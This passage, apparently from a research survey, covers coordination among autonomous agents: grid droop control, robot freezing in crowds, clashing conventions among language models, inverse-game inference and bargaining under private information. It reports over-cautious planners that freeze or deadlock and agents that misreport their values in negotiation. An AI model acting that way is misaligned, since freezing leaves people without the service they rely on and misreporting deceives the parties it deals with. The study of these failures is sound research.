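A droop of 5% means a 5% fall in frequency would take the generator from zero to full output. On a 50 Hz grid, a fall of 0.1 Hz is 0.2%, so a generator with 5% droop raises its output by 4% of its capacity. A 100-megawatt unit adds 4 megawatts and a 200-megawatt unit adds 8. If these are the only units responding and demand rises by 12 megawatts, the frequency settles at 49.9 Hz, and each unit supplies a share of the increase in proportion to its capacity. The owners exchange no messages, and neither needs to know the other's costs or even that the other's unit exists.

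Droop allows the frequency to sag a little, which gives the generators only one stable way to share the load. If both aimed for exactly 50 Hz, many ways of dividing the 12 megawatts would achieve that, so they would face the same kind of selection problem as the two cars. Their meters would also disagree slightly. If one read a little high and the other a little low, the first generator would keep cutting its output while the second kept raising it. Batteries and microgrids can also follow the droop rule through the electronics that connect them to the grid.

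The rule still depends on units having spare capacity and on owners not secretly changing their settings. If the larger unit is already at full output, the smaller one has to supply all 12 megawatts, and the frequency falls to 49.7 Hz. If the larger unit's owner doubles its droop to 10%, its share drops from 8 megawatts to 6, and the smaller unit makes up the difference. Grid operators can prevent such changes by specifying the setting and testing it. They also need a slower control, usually with central signals, to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz. Simple local rules can also cause problems when many devices follow them, since many solar installations with the same disconnection threshold can all switch off at once.

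### When every path looks unsafe

A rule that guards against the worst case can leave a robot with no permitted action. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

One cause is that uncertainty grows with time. A pedestrian's position may be predictable to within half a metre one second ahead, but only to within several metres a few seconds later. With enough pedestrians, the areas they might occupy overlap and cover every path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not be enough, because people in a crowd make room for one another. A robot that ignores this will find no opening, even though one would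 appear if it moved forward.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot planners in 488 runs through human crowds for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. A planner that modelled people and the robot as cooperating to avoid each other performed about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. These results are a serious problem for the view that rules can replace inference, because modelling how people will make room is a form of inference.

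Sometimes the bound is just badly drawn. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that had to stay 0.8 metres from every point its laser scanner detected. This closed off all the narrow passages, so the robot got stuck. When the researchers replaced the fixed distance with an ellipse, half as wide as it was long, around the robot's body, the robot walked through safely.

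Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the general problem. They reject a reading of the duty of care under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. They also point out that preparing for a front car that could stop instantly means treating every moving car as a stationary one. By the figures in the table, that would cut the lane's capacity by more than a third. But choosing reasonable numbers solves only part of the problem. If drivers keep cutting into the 40-metre gap, the car has to keep falling back, like the robot Soni and Fox describe, which freezes because pedestrians have learned that it always yields.

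Telling a language model to be careful has a similar effect. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle try to cross the same point. Players earned points for going first and lost points for changing speed or, most of all, for colliding. The researchers then put five language models in the players' place at 6,924 moments from recordings of the games. When the prompt put avoiding collisions ahead of going first, the models' estimated risk of collision fell, but they were also much less likely than people to go first.

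### Pulling over to opposite sides

Agents also have to follow the same fixed rules. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, but a driver who perfectly follows the opposite rule from everyone else is dangerous.

In the emergency-vehicle experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 Vision described each scene on a two-lane road in words, and each car's language model then chose a move, such as changing to the right lane. Models trained on American and Indian rules blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained models.

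The test was simple, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, with no real sensors or continuous steering. Real driving software would also identify the country it was in, but subtler differences between companies, such as how long their cars wait at a four-way stop, would be harder to notice in advance.

Hammond and colleagues expected such failures to become less common as models improved. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) later tested more than 20 models on games that reward players for making the same choice without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, but they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on culture, as many driving customs do.

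Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that newer models can invent clashing conventions without special training. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can turn on a light for her partner, Bob, who has to guess the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. Each treated its choice as the obvious one, although nothing in the game favoured either. Later models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

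Hayler and colleagues also built a version of the narrow gap, inspired by a 2024 video of two Waymos that each tried to yield to the other. Two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel with room for only one in the middle, and they lose a point for every turn until they have swapped places. Paired with itself, Grok 4.1 Fast never failed in 50 runs, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of them. These agents could see each other's moves and try again, whereas Bob had only one guess. But two copies of the same model have the same habits, so the result is weak evidence about cars from rival companies.

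A turn-taking rule can help agents that would otherwise act simultaneously. *DPBench* (2026) uses a puzzle in which philosophers around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. If everyone takes one fork and waits for another, they deadlock and nobody eats. When the models acted simultaneously without messages, between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs ended in deadlock, compared with 13% for agents that chose at random. When they acted one at a time, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the random agents never deadlocked. The exceptions were Grok 4.1, which still deadlocked in 25% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.5, which did so in 60% because it waited too often.

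Companies could also agree on a general principle instead of a detailed rule. Hayler and colleagues told both players to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equally good one. In the cat and dog game, the models then always removed the wall. In another game, two agents had to cross a bridge that would collapse if both stayed on it too long. With the instruction, the bridge stopped collapsing in Grok's runs, but the share of failed runs rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. RSS would cause the same kind of deadlock at the narrow gap.

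### Norms that change with experience

Li and colleagues think it is a mistake to write rules in advance, because designers can't foresee every situation that independently built agents will create, and the agents' objectives may change as they learn. A competitive relationship may also become cooperative, as might happen if two microgrids start to trade. Li and colleagues instead propose giving agents "dynamic norms" that develop through experience.

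In their framework, a norm includes the network of relationships between agents, the effects agents have on one another, what they expect of one another, and the protocols that govern their behaviour. A protocol can be a strict limit on an agent's actions or a penalty added to its objective. Their example of a penalty is

J′ = J − αH,

where J is the agent's original payoff, H measures how much of a shared resource it hoards, and α is the size of the penalty. Suppose a vehicle charger gains 3 cents for every kilowatt-hour it takes beyond its share of a line. With α at 2 cents, it still gains by hoarding. If neighbours suffer and α rises to 4 cents, it loses a cent each time and stops.

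Agents also keep a trust score for each relationship and update it with experience. Cars learn to rely on one that signals consistently, so they hesitate less around it, and to give more room to one that brakes erratically. Li and colleagues imagine cars testing how closely they can follow one another and learning from the occasional minor collision. Such collisions would be hard to justify to the people in the other car, so much of this learning would have to happen in simulation.

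They describe how a protocol p might settle down with the equation

dp/dt = −γ(p − p*),

where p* is the protocol that the agents are moving towards and γ is how fast they adjust. The distance from p* halves every 0.69/γ units of time, so with γ at 0.1 per day it halves in about a week. If p* is itself moving by one unit a day, the agents never catch up and remain about 10 units behind. Li and colleagues accept that protocols may never converge.

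Gradual adjustment works better for penalties than for conventions. If a share x of drivers keep right and the rest keep left, two drivers who meet at random clash with probability 2x(1 − x). This is zero when everyone agrees, but it reaches 50% halfway through a gradual change. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, everyone changed on the same morning. Separate groups of agents could also settle on different conventions, as the American and Indian models did.

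The proposal is a position paper with no experiments, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a study in which language models playing driving games developed social norms, including caution where collisions were likely. But people may not share the norms that machines develop. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of models each developed shared ways of referring to things, but mixed pairs consistently failed to do so, even when the researchers prompted the models to behave more like people.

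Yang and colleagues took a middle course by learning norms from people and writing them down. They compared good and bad encounters among the 3,456 in their recordings and found three differences. In good encounters, the outcome became clear early, one side's willingness to yield matched the other's wish to go, and both recognised who was better placed to go first. Models given these principles generally balanced safety and progress better. In live play with people, a small program trained on the principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline program and 43% more than pairs of people did. Telling the models to infer the other player's intention before acting did not significantly improve safety. These results are encouraging for explicit norms, although the players could only change speed and lost only points in a collision.

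### Checking a rule that keeps changing

Supporters of fixed rules reply that nobody can properly check a norm that is still changing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one fatality per million hours, and they think the public will expect driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this through test driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Even then, a car with twice the target rate of fatal accidents would have about a 14% chance of passing the test without one. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again, and software that rewrote its own norms would be changing all the time.

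Their target is very demanding. Matching human drivers would take only about 30 million miles by the same reasoning, and Waymo's cars have driven more than seven times that. But Waymo can test each new version of its software before releasing it. If cars from several companies adapted to one another on the road, they might form a combination that no company had tested. Li and colleagues recognise that such behaviour would be hard to predict and that responsibility for any harm could be unclear. They call for real-time monitoring and a fixed framework that limits how far agents can revise their goals.

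That suggests a compromise in which norms adapt within fixed limits. For example, a car could learn when to let others merge, while RSS sets its minimum following distance. The car's makers would have to verify only the limits, since RSS does not depend on how the rest of the planner works. Li and colleagues' framework already allows protocols to act as safety constraints.

The limits would still depend on how other cars behave. The 40-metre gap is safe only if the car in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If another company's cars learned to brake harder because the cars behind always left plenty of room, the proof that the gap is safe would no longer hold. Regulators would have to apply the limits to every company's cars. The limits also don't specify what a car should do in situations their designers left out, and the car may then stop, as robotaxis have done at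 dark traffic signals.

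## Whether behaviour reveals intention

In the braking example at the narrow gap, car A used a model in which drivers brake in 80% of intervals if they mean to yield and in 20% if they mean to go. After B braked twice, A calculated a 1/17 chance that B would go, so A went.

Suppose B's driver is cautious and brakes in 60% of intervals even when they mean to go. The probability of two brakings in a row is then 0.36 if B means to go and 0.64 if B means to yield. If both intentions were equally likely at the start, the true probability that B goes is 0.36. A expects to lose 5.9 seconds on average by going and 9.7 by waiting, but the true averages are 36 and 8.2 seconds.

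Watching for longer makes A more confident without making it much better informed. Each braking should multiply the odds that B will yield by 4/3, but A multiplies them by 4. After five brakings, A puts the odds at about 1,000 to 1, when they are actually about 4 to 1. With the right model, A would need to see eight brakings in a row before going, instead of two. The mistake matters even if few drivers are cautious. If A cannot tell cautious drivers from others, it should wait after two brakings whenever more than about 9% of the drivers who mean to go are cautious.

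### Different objectives, same behaviour

Even a correct model cannot separate two objectives that lead to the same actions. Jain and colleagues simulated two cars on a single-lane road, where the rear driver's preferred speed was usually near either 6 or 14 metres per second. When the front car was going faster than that preferred speed, their system identified the preference with little uncertainty. When the front car held the rear car up, the estimate stayed close to the initial one, with a peak near each of the two speeds. The system was right to remain uncertain, because a driver stuck behind a slow lorry behaves in much the same way whether they want to go a little faster or a lot faster. Their preference becomes visible only when the road clears, which is when another driver most needs to know it.

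The problem also arises when nothing is in the way. *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025) works out the whole set of costs that would produce a given equilibrium in games where movement follows linear equations and costs are quadratic, which makes the mathematics manageable. In its three-player example, the method has four equations for each player at each step, and 13 unknowns.

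More data would shrink some of these sets but not all of them. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) contains a two-player game in which a second pair of weights, 1/2 and 2, produces the same path as the true pair from any starting position, so an observer who saw only the paths could never learn which pair was right.

### Which game are the drivers playing?

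At the narrow gap, car B yields in one equilibrium and goes first in the other, so an observer who sees B yield cannot conclude that it is timid. Even an observer who knew both cars' objectives could not tell from them which equilibrium the cars would reach. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) identifies this equilibrium selection problem as the hard part of driving interactions in general.

One response is to infer the equilibrium as well as the objectives. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), a robot starts with many guesses about how everyone will behave and solves the game from each, finding several equilibria. It compares each equilibrium's predictions with what the others do, then plays its own part in the most probable one. This works well if the others have already settled on an equilibrium, but not if they are waiting to see what the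 robot does, because their behaviour does not yet indicate which equilibrium they will follow.

The observer also has to know who is reacting to whom. In the earlier example of two cars moving over to pass each other, A moved by 0.4 metres and B by 0.8. Assuming that they chose at the same time, the observer concluded that A's weight on clearance, θ_A, was 0.5 and B's was 1. Now suppose that A moved first, knowing that B would respond. B's best response makes up half of whatever clearance is still missing, so A minimises

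θ_A (2 − u_A)² / 4 + u_A²,

where u_A is the distance A moves. A chooses 0.4 metres if θ_A is 1. The same movements now imply that the two cars care equally about clearance, and that A moved less only because it could rely on B. The two estimates make different predictions about new situations. If B were a parked van, A would move over by 0.67 metres according to the first and by 1 metre according to the second.

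Real drivers act both concurrently and in sequence. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined 11,879 interactions from six sets of traffic recordings. They noted when each vehicle's speed began to depart from what its route alone would require, and counted two changes as concurrent if they came within 0.4 seconds of each other. In one dataset, 59% of merges were concurrent and 37% were sequential. Where vehicles' paths crossed or met head-on, the figures were 44% and 49%. When drivers acted in sequence, they usually kept the same order throughout, as the leader–follower model assumes. But the second vehicle did not always respond measurably to the first, so even the order of events is weak evidence about who is influencing whom.

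### What each car thinks the other wants

Standard inverse games assume that the agents know one another's objectives and that only the observer has to guess. This assumption fails at the intersection that Ren and colleagues simulated, where the aggressive car crept forward only because it mistakenly thought the other car was aggressive too.

The two drivers moving over to pass each other can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose each gives clearance a weight of 1 but thinks the other gives it a weight of 3. Each expects the other to move over by 1.2 metres, so each moves only 0.4 metres, and they end up 1.2 metres short of the ideal gap. An observer who assumes that each driver knows the other's weight divides the 0.4 metres each moved by the 1.2-metre shortfall and concludes that both weights are 1/3. The observer underestimates how much the drivers care about clearance, because each moved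 less, expecting the other to move more.

Level-2 inference tries to recover both what each agent wants and what it believes the others want. Researchers introduced level-2 inverse games for this purpose in 2025 and have since revised the method. Agent i has a set of parameters Θ_i, made up of its own objective and its estimate of everyone else's. It solves the game that it believes it is in, which gives a path for every agent, but it controls only its own. What an observer sees is therefore one path from each of several different games. If y_i is agent i's observed path and x_i(Θ_i) is its own path in the game it believes in, the simplest version of the method is to

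minimise Σ ‖y_i − x_i(Θ_i)‖² over Θ_1, …, Θ_N,

where the sum runs over all N agents. Two cars have four objectives and beliefs to estimate instead of two objectives, and ten cars have 100 instead of ten.

The extra unknowns make it easier for different explanations to fit the same behaviour. A car that moves over by 0.4 metres may have a weight of 1 and estimate the other car's at 3, or have a weight of 0.5 and estimate the other's at 1. A single movement cannot show which is correct. A longer encounter provides more evidence, but only while the cars' beliefs still affect what they do.

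The best explanation is also hard to find because the error is not a convex function of the parameters, even in games with linear movement and quadratic costs. A program that keeps reducing the error may therefore stop at a local minimum instead of the best fit. The researchers proved that the function is not convex by giving a counterexample with two agents and two candidate explanations, whose errors are 0.0612 and 0.6025. If the function were convex, the explanation halfway between them would have an error no greater than their average, 0.332, but its error is 0.4041.

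They also put bounds on how badly standard inference fits agents who misunderstand one another. In these simple games, a matrix M_j describes the equilibrium conditions of the game that agent j believes in, and z_j is that game's solution. Let M̌ describe a single compromise game. The smallest error L that standard inference can achieve then satisfies

L ≤ ½ Σ [σ_max(M_j − M̌) ‖z_j‖ / σ_min(M̌)]²,

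where σ_max and σ_min are the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. The lower bound depends on the same differences, M_j − M̌, but counts only their effect on agent j's own movements. Both bounds are zero if the agents all have the same game in mind, and both grow with the square of their disagreement. So when misunderstandings affect how the agents move, there is a minimum error that no amount of extra data will remove.

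The main experiment is a simulated lane change. One car is already in the lane that both want, and the other is almost alongside, trying to join it. The cars must stay 2 metres apart. Each plans 1.5 seconds ahead and revises its plan every 0.3 seconds. The researchers ran 64 simulations, varying each car's belief about the other's target lane position. When both beliefs were correct, the lane change went smoothly. With moderate errors it still succeeded, sometimes with aggressive manoeuvres. Somewhat larger errors produced a deadlock that eventually cleared, and the largest often produced one that did not.

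The researchers then applied both kinds of inference to a run in which the deadlock cleared. Both recovered the cars' true objectives by the end, but only the level-2 method could represent the misunderstanding. During the deadlock, it inferred that each car believed the other was heading for the middle of the road, which would have explained the standoff but was wrong. Once the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly found that car's actual belief about the first. It never fully recovered the first car's belief about the second, because that belief no longer affected how either car moved after they had separated. It did correctly infer that the first car mistakenly believed the second preferred the other lane.

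This is good evidence that mismatched beliefs can cause deadlocks and that standard inference cannot describe them. It is weaker evidence that a car could use level-2 inference to escape one, since the inference identified the correct explanation only after the deadlock had begun to clear. The test also made inference easier than it would be in real traffic. An outside observer saw both cars' positions to within about 10 centimetres and knew everything about their objectives except the target lane. The cars' beliefs also stayed fixed, whereas real drivers would revise theirs as they watched.

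However, experience does not always correct a false belief. If A wrongly thinks that B never yields, A yields every time and B goes every time, so nothing A sees contradicts its belief. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) discusses it alongside Berk–Nash equilibrium. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, every model a player considers may be wrong, and the player settles on the one that best fits what it sees.

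### Testing language models on hidden intent

*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests whether language models can infer intentions from behaviour and act on them. Every half second of simulated time, the model reads a description of the positions, speeds and recent movements on the road, and chooses to proceed, yield or stop. At an unmarked junction, the other car is either committed to going or willing to yield. At a crossing, a pedestrian either steps out or only seems about to. In a merge, a car in the target lane either makes room or does not. The simulator fixes the other party's intention at the start of each episode and never reveals it. The score depends on whether the model gets through safely, regardless of how well it explains itself.

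Kumar ran each of six models 200 times in each situation. The table compares their success rates with those of a driver that always proceeds and a short set of scripted rules that respond to the other party's behaviour.

| | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 56% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 44% | 50% | 62% |
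| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 17% | 52% | 56% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 62% | 39% | 47% |
| Always proceed | 49% | 61% | 64% | 58% |
| Scripted rules | 89% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% or 100% |

The last row has two figures because Kumar's tables give different results for the junction. With either figure, three of the six models did worse on average than a driver that ignores everyone else, and all six did worse than that driver in the merge. The best models at the junction tended to do badly with pedestrians. DeepSeek, for example, ran out of time in 65% of the pedestrian episodes. In one episode that Kumar shows, it braked for a pedestrian who only seemed about to step out, then kept edging forward without ever clearing the crossing.

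Reading the other car's intention correctly was not enough to get through the junction. Mistral Small chose the right manoeuvre for that hidden intention 92% of the time but got through only 58% of the time.

Kumar first tried to make the test harder by adding random errors to the movements that the models saw. This had no effect, because the models could average out the errors over several turns. Deception made the test much harder. At the hardest level of the junction test, a committed car brakes gently as if to yield, then carries on once the model acts on that signal. Qwen's success rate fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 90% to 60%, while Gemini's stayed near 100%, apparently because it waited for the other car to commit itself. The same applies at the narrow gap, where watching for longer helps A if B's braking is merely noisy, but helps little if braking does not mean what A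 thinks it means.

Most of these models were small or older, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. The other road users also respond to the model's movements without trying to infer its intentions, so the benchmark leaves out the mutual guessing that caused the lane-change deadlocks.

### Do planners need the true objective?

Defenders of inference can accept much of this and reply that a car only needs to predict others' behaviour accurately, which it can do without knowing their true objectives. If two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, choosing the wrong one does no harm.

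Ren and Kamgarpour's results support this. In 100 randomly generated games, the costs they recovered reproduced the players' behaviour almost exactly, but were often only one possibility among many. They also simulated three cars crossing an unsignalised intersection. With 100 recorded crossings, the average error in the reconstructed paths was 0.10, close to the 0.07 they got when they knew the cars' policies exactly. With 20 crossings, it was 0.47. A car meeting an unfamiliar driver has seen only part of one crossing, so it would have to rely heavily on what it had learned from other drivers.

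The reply holds only if the new encounter has the same options, order of moves and beliefs as the old ones. The observer who thought that both passing cars had a weight of 1/3 could predict their next meeting perfectly if the cars still misunderstood each other. But if one of them met a parked van, the observer would expect it to move over by half a metre when it would actually move a full metre.

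In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) assume that other drivers react to the intention a car's path expresses, not to the path's exact shape. Their system therefore predicts other drivers' reactions once for each broad intention, rather than for every possible path, and then looks for the best path within each intention. It set new records on two driving benchmarks, nuPlan and interPlan, with the largest gains in scenes where the vehicles had to interact.

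Good predictions must also be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Car A is badly calibrated, since it gives B a 6% chance of going in situations where B goes 36% of the time. A company could discover this from its records without learning why B brakes. A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In these situations, A's forecasts would score 0.32, and a forecast of 36% would score 0.23.

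*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) applies such scores to robot planners and finds that overconfident forecasts led to safety violations, while underconfident ones made the robot freeze.

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, point out that researchers often judge forecasts of pedestrians' movements only by their average distance from the pedestrians' actual positions. Many forecasting programs also draw an ellipse meant to contain the pedestrian with a given probability, for example 90%, which a planner uses to choose a safe path. The usual training method can make these ellipses much too small or too large. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained existing programs to get both the position and the size of the ellipses right, and a robot planning with the improved forecasts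 did better in scenes taken from real crowds. The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, though, so this result shows the value of correctly sized ellipses where nobody is bargaining.

### Planning for several intentions at once

A planner can also consider several explanations for the other car's behaviour instead of committing to one. Jain and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection, where the other car was equally likely to go straight or turn left across the robot's path. The table covers the left turns. A collision in the table means that the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the other car's intention.

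| What the robot planned for | Collisions when the other car arrived first | Collisions when the robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| All the intentions it considered possible | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| The most probable intention | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| The intention that best fitted the car's movements | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| A random guess based on typical drivers | 17.8% | 7.6% |

Watching the other car barely helped the third planner, because its best fit was nearly arbitrary until that car began to turn. The first two planners took into account how often drivers turn left. Planning for every possibility sometimes made the robot slightly too cautious when the other car went straight.

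These large differences answer much of the objection that behaviour is ambiguous. They do not fully answer the objection that the model may be wrong, because the robot learned how often drivers turn from the same simulator that later tested it. Suppose, for example, that half of the drivers who mean to go at the narrow gap are cautious. The true chance that B goes after braking twice is then 24%, and A should wait. If A allows for cautious drivers but assumes they make up only 5% of those who mean to go, it estimates the chance at 8% and goes.

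Planning for many possible intentions used to take too long. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) compares an older planning method with a new one. As the number of possible intentions rose from two to ten, the older method's computing time grew 83-fold, while the new one's grew tenfold from a much lower starting point. Including a few unlikely kinds of driver is therefore becoming practical.

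*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, calls planners passive if they take the probabilities of others' intentions as given, and active if they allow for the effect of the car's own movements. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) takes the active approach, combining probing with a running estimate of several possible intentions. At the gap, A might probe by edging forward. If B then stops, A has learned how B responds to a car edging towards it, but B may have meant to go until A moved.

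## Whether agents with private information can reach good agreements

With a negotiation protocol, agents don't have to infer one another's intentions from their movements, but each must still decide whether to believe what the other reports about its own position. In the earlier trade between two microgrids, the seller could sell its power to the utility for $5, the buyer would otherwise have paid $25, and using the line cost $4. They agreed on 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, which split the $16 surplus equally.

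Suppose the buyer falsely says that it can buy the power elsewhere for 21 cents. The surplus then appears to be $12, so an equal split gives the seller $6 and the price falls to 11 cents. The buyer's true alternative still costs $25, so its gain rises from $8 to $10. Claiming 17 cents to an honest seller would raise the buyer's gain to $12. Likewise, a seller that claimed it could sell elsewhere for 15 cents would gain $13 from an honest buyer. But if both tell these lies, the apparent surplus is 17 − 15 − 4, or minus $2, and software that follows the protocol correctly will call off a trade worth $16.

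Cars that paid for lane changes would have the same incentive to misreport. In the earlier example, the change saved the requesting car 12 seconds, delayed the other car by 2 seconds, and led to a payment worth 7 seconds. If the requesting car claimed to save only 6 seconds, the payment would fall to 4 seconds and its net gain would rise from 5 seconds to 8.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

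Better protocols can reduce these losses, but there is a limit to what any protocol can do. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller with a single indivisible item and one buyer. Each party knows its own cost or value. It knows only the range of the other's, and how likely each part of that range is, with no part ruled out. The cost and the value are independent, and both parties care only about their average gain in money. If the two ranges overlap, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

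- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own cost or value.
- No outsider puts in money.

The second condition does not exclude haggling, in which everyone bluffs, because any equilibrium of a haggling procedure has an honest equivalent. A program could collect both parties' true positions, work out how each would have bluffed, and apply the outcome those bluffs would have produced. Neither party would have a reason to lie to the program, because it already accounts for the bluffing each would have done. The theorem therefore covers alternating offers and radio messages as well as sealed bids.

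An example shows how much the parties lose. The seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both parties name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. A buyer that raises its offer b slightly will win a few more trades, each worth v − b to it, but it pays half of the increase on every trade it would have made anyway. The seller faces the mirror image of this choice. In the equilibrium where both prices are linear functions, the two effects balance when

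seller's price = 2c/3 + 1/4,

buyer's price = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's asking price only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. For example, if c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way. These are the trades with the least to gain, so the parties still capture about 84% of the possible gains (an average of 9/64, compared with 1/6 under perfect trading). Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better in this case.

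A subsidy could recover the rest. If the buyer paid the seller's reported cost and the seller received the buyer's reported value, neither could improve its own price by lying. But an outsider would have to cover the difference, v − c, on every trade. This subsidy would average 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade, and no smaller subsidy would work.

Microgrids with batteries are in a similar position. If the utility buys at 10 cents and sells at 30, stored power could be worth anything between those prices to either the buyer or the seller. If every value in that range is equally likely, the split-the-difference procedure would produce a trade only when the power was worth at least 5 cents more to the buyer than to the seller.

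Agents can also reach efficient agreements in some cases that the theorem's conditions exclude. Without batteries or flexible demand, both microgrids know that the power is worth 10 cents to the seller and 30 to the buyer, so a price of 20 cents always benefits both. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another example, where the seller's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Every worthwhile trade then happens at a fixed price of 2.

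The textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites a proof that the theorem's result can fail when quantities are continuous, as they are with electricity. It also cites work showing that the distribution of private information matters, which could help neighbours with solar panels, since they sit under the same clouds. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. A designer would have to check that these exceptions apply to a given microgrid.

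### Commitments that clash

Even if both microgrids could prove what their alternatives were, they might fail to divide the $16. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives three main reasons why rational agents end up with an outcome they would all like to avoid. They may have private information that they prefer to hide, be unable to bind themselves to a deal, or miscoordinate. Clifton is concerned with AI systems far more powerful than a microgrid's controller and with outcomes as bad as war, but the main example of miscoordination fits the microgrids well. In that example, each side commits to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to, and the demands are incompatible.

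Such commitments can be reasonable when the agents make them. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 70% chance that the buyer will settle for a gain of $4 and a 30% chance that it will insist on $8. By committing to take $12, the seller can expect to earn $8.40, slightly more than the $8 from an equal split. If the buyer thinks the same about the seller, it will also commit to taking $12. The seller's software then rejects any price below 17 cents, the buyer's rejects any price above 9 cents, and they lose the whole surplus. Knowing each other's costs would not have helped, because neither knew how much the other would insist on.

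*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but differ slightly over what counts as bullying. One judges this by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier example with a price cap, these solutions gave prices of 13 and about 11.2 cents. A seller that refused to accept less than 13 cents and a buyer that refused to pay more than about 11.2 would never trade, even though each could cite a respected theory of fair bargaining.

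Agents could instead make conditional commitments, such as agreeing to use a second procedure if their first demands clash. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) models agents that choose bargaining programs that can respond to each other. One example program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Conditional commitments can therefore help an agent exploit a weak opponent as well as avoid a clash with a strong one. They also require a way to inspect the other side's program. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and rival companies would have commercial reasons to refuse.

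### Two fair schedules

Agents may also clash because their designers had different ideas of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents that follow different principles for choosing among agreements that would benefit everyone. Their main example, with the payoffs multiplied by ten, could describe two microgrids, A and B, that share a battery and cannot pay each other. One schedule saves A $40 a month and B $10, while the other saves each $20. If they try to follow different schedules, neither saves anything.

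The first schedule saves more in total, but the second saves more for the microgrid that benefits less. Choosing between them by coin toss gives the microgrids average savings of $30 and $15, which satisfies Nash's rule because the product of the two savings is largest. An engineer could reasonably program any of these three options.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning programs on a repeated version of this game and on a more complicated coin-collecting game, then paired programs from separate training runs. Programs trained on the same principle as their new partners did slightly worse than with their training partners, and those trained on a different principle did much worse. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, programs typically cooperated with new partners too. The players knew one another's payoffs throughout, so private information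 did not cause the failures.

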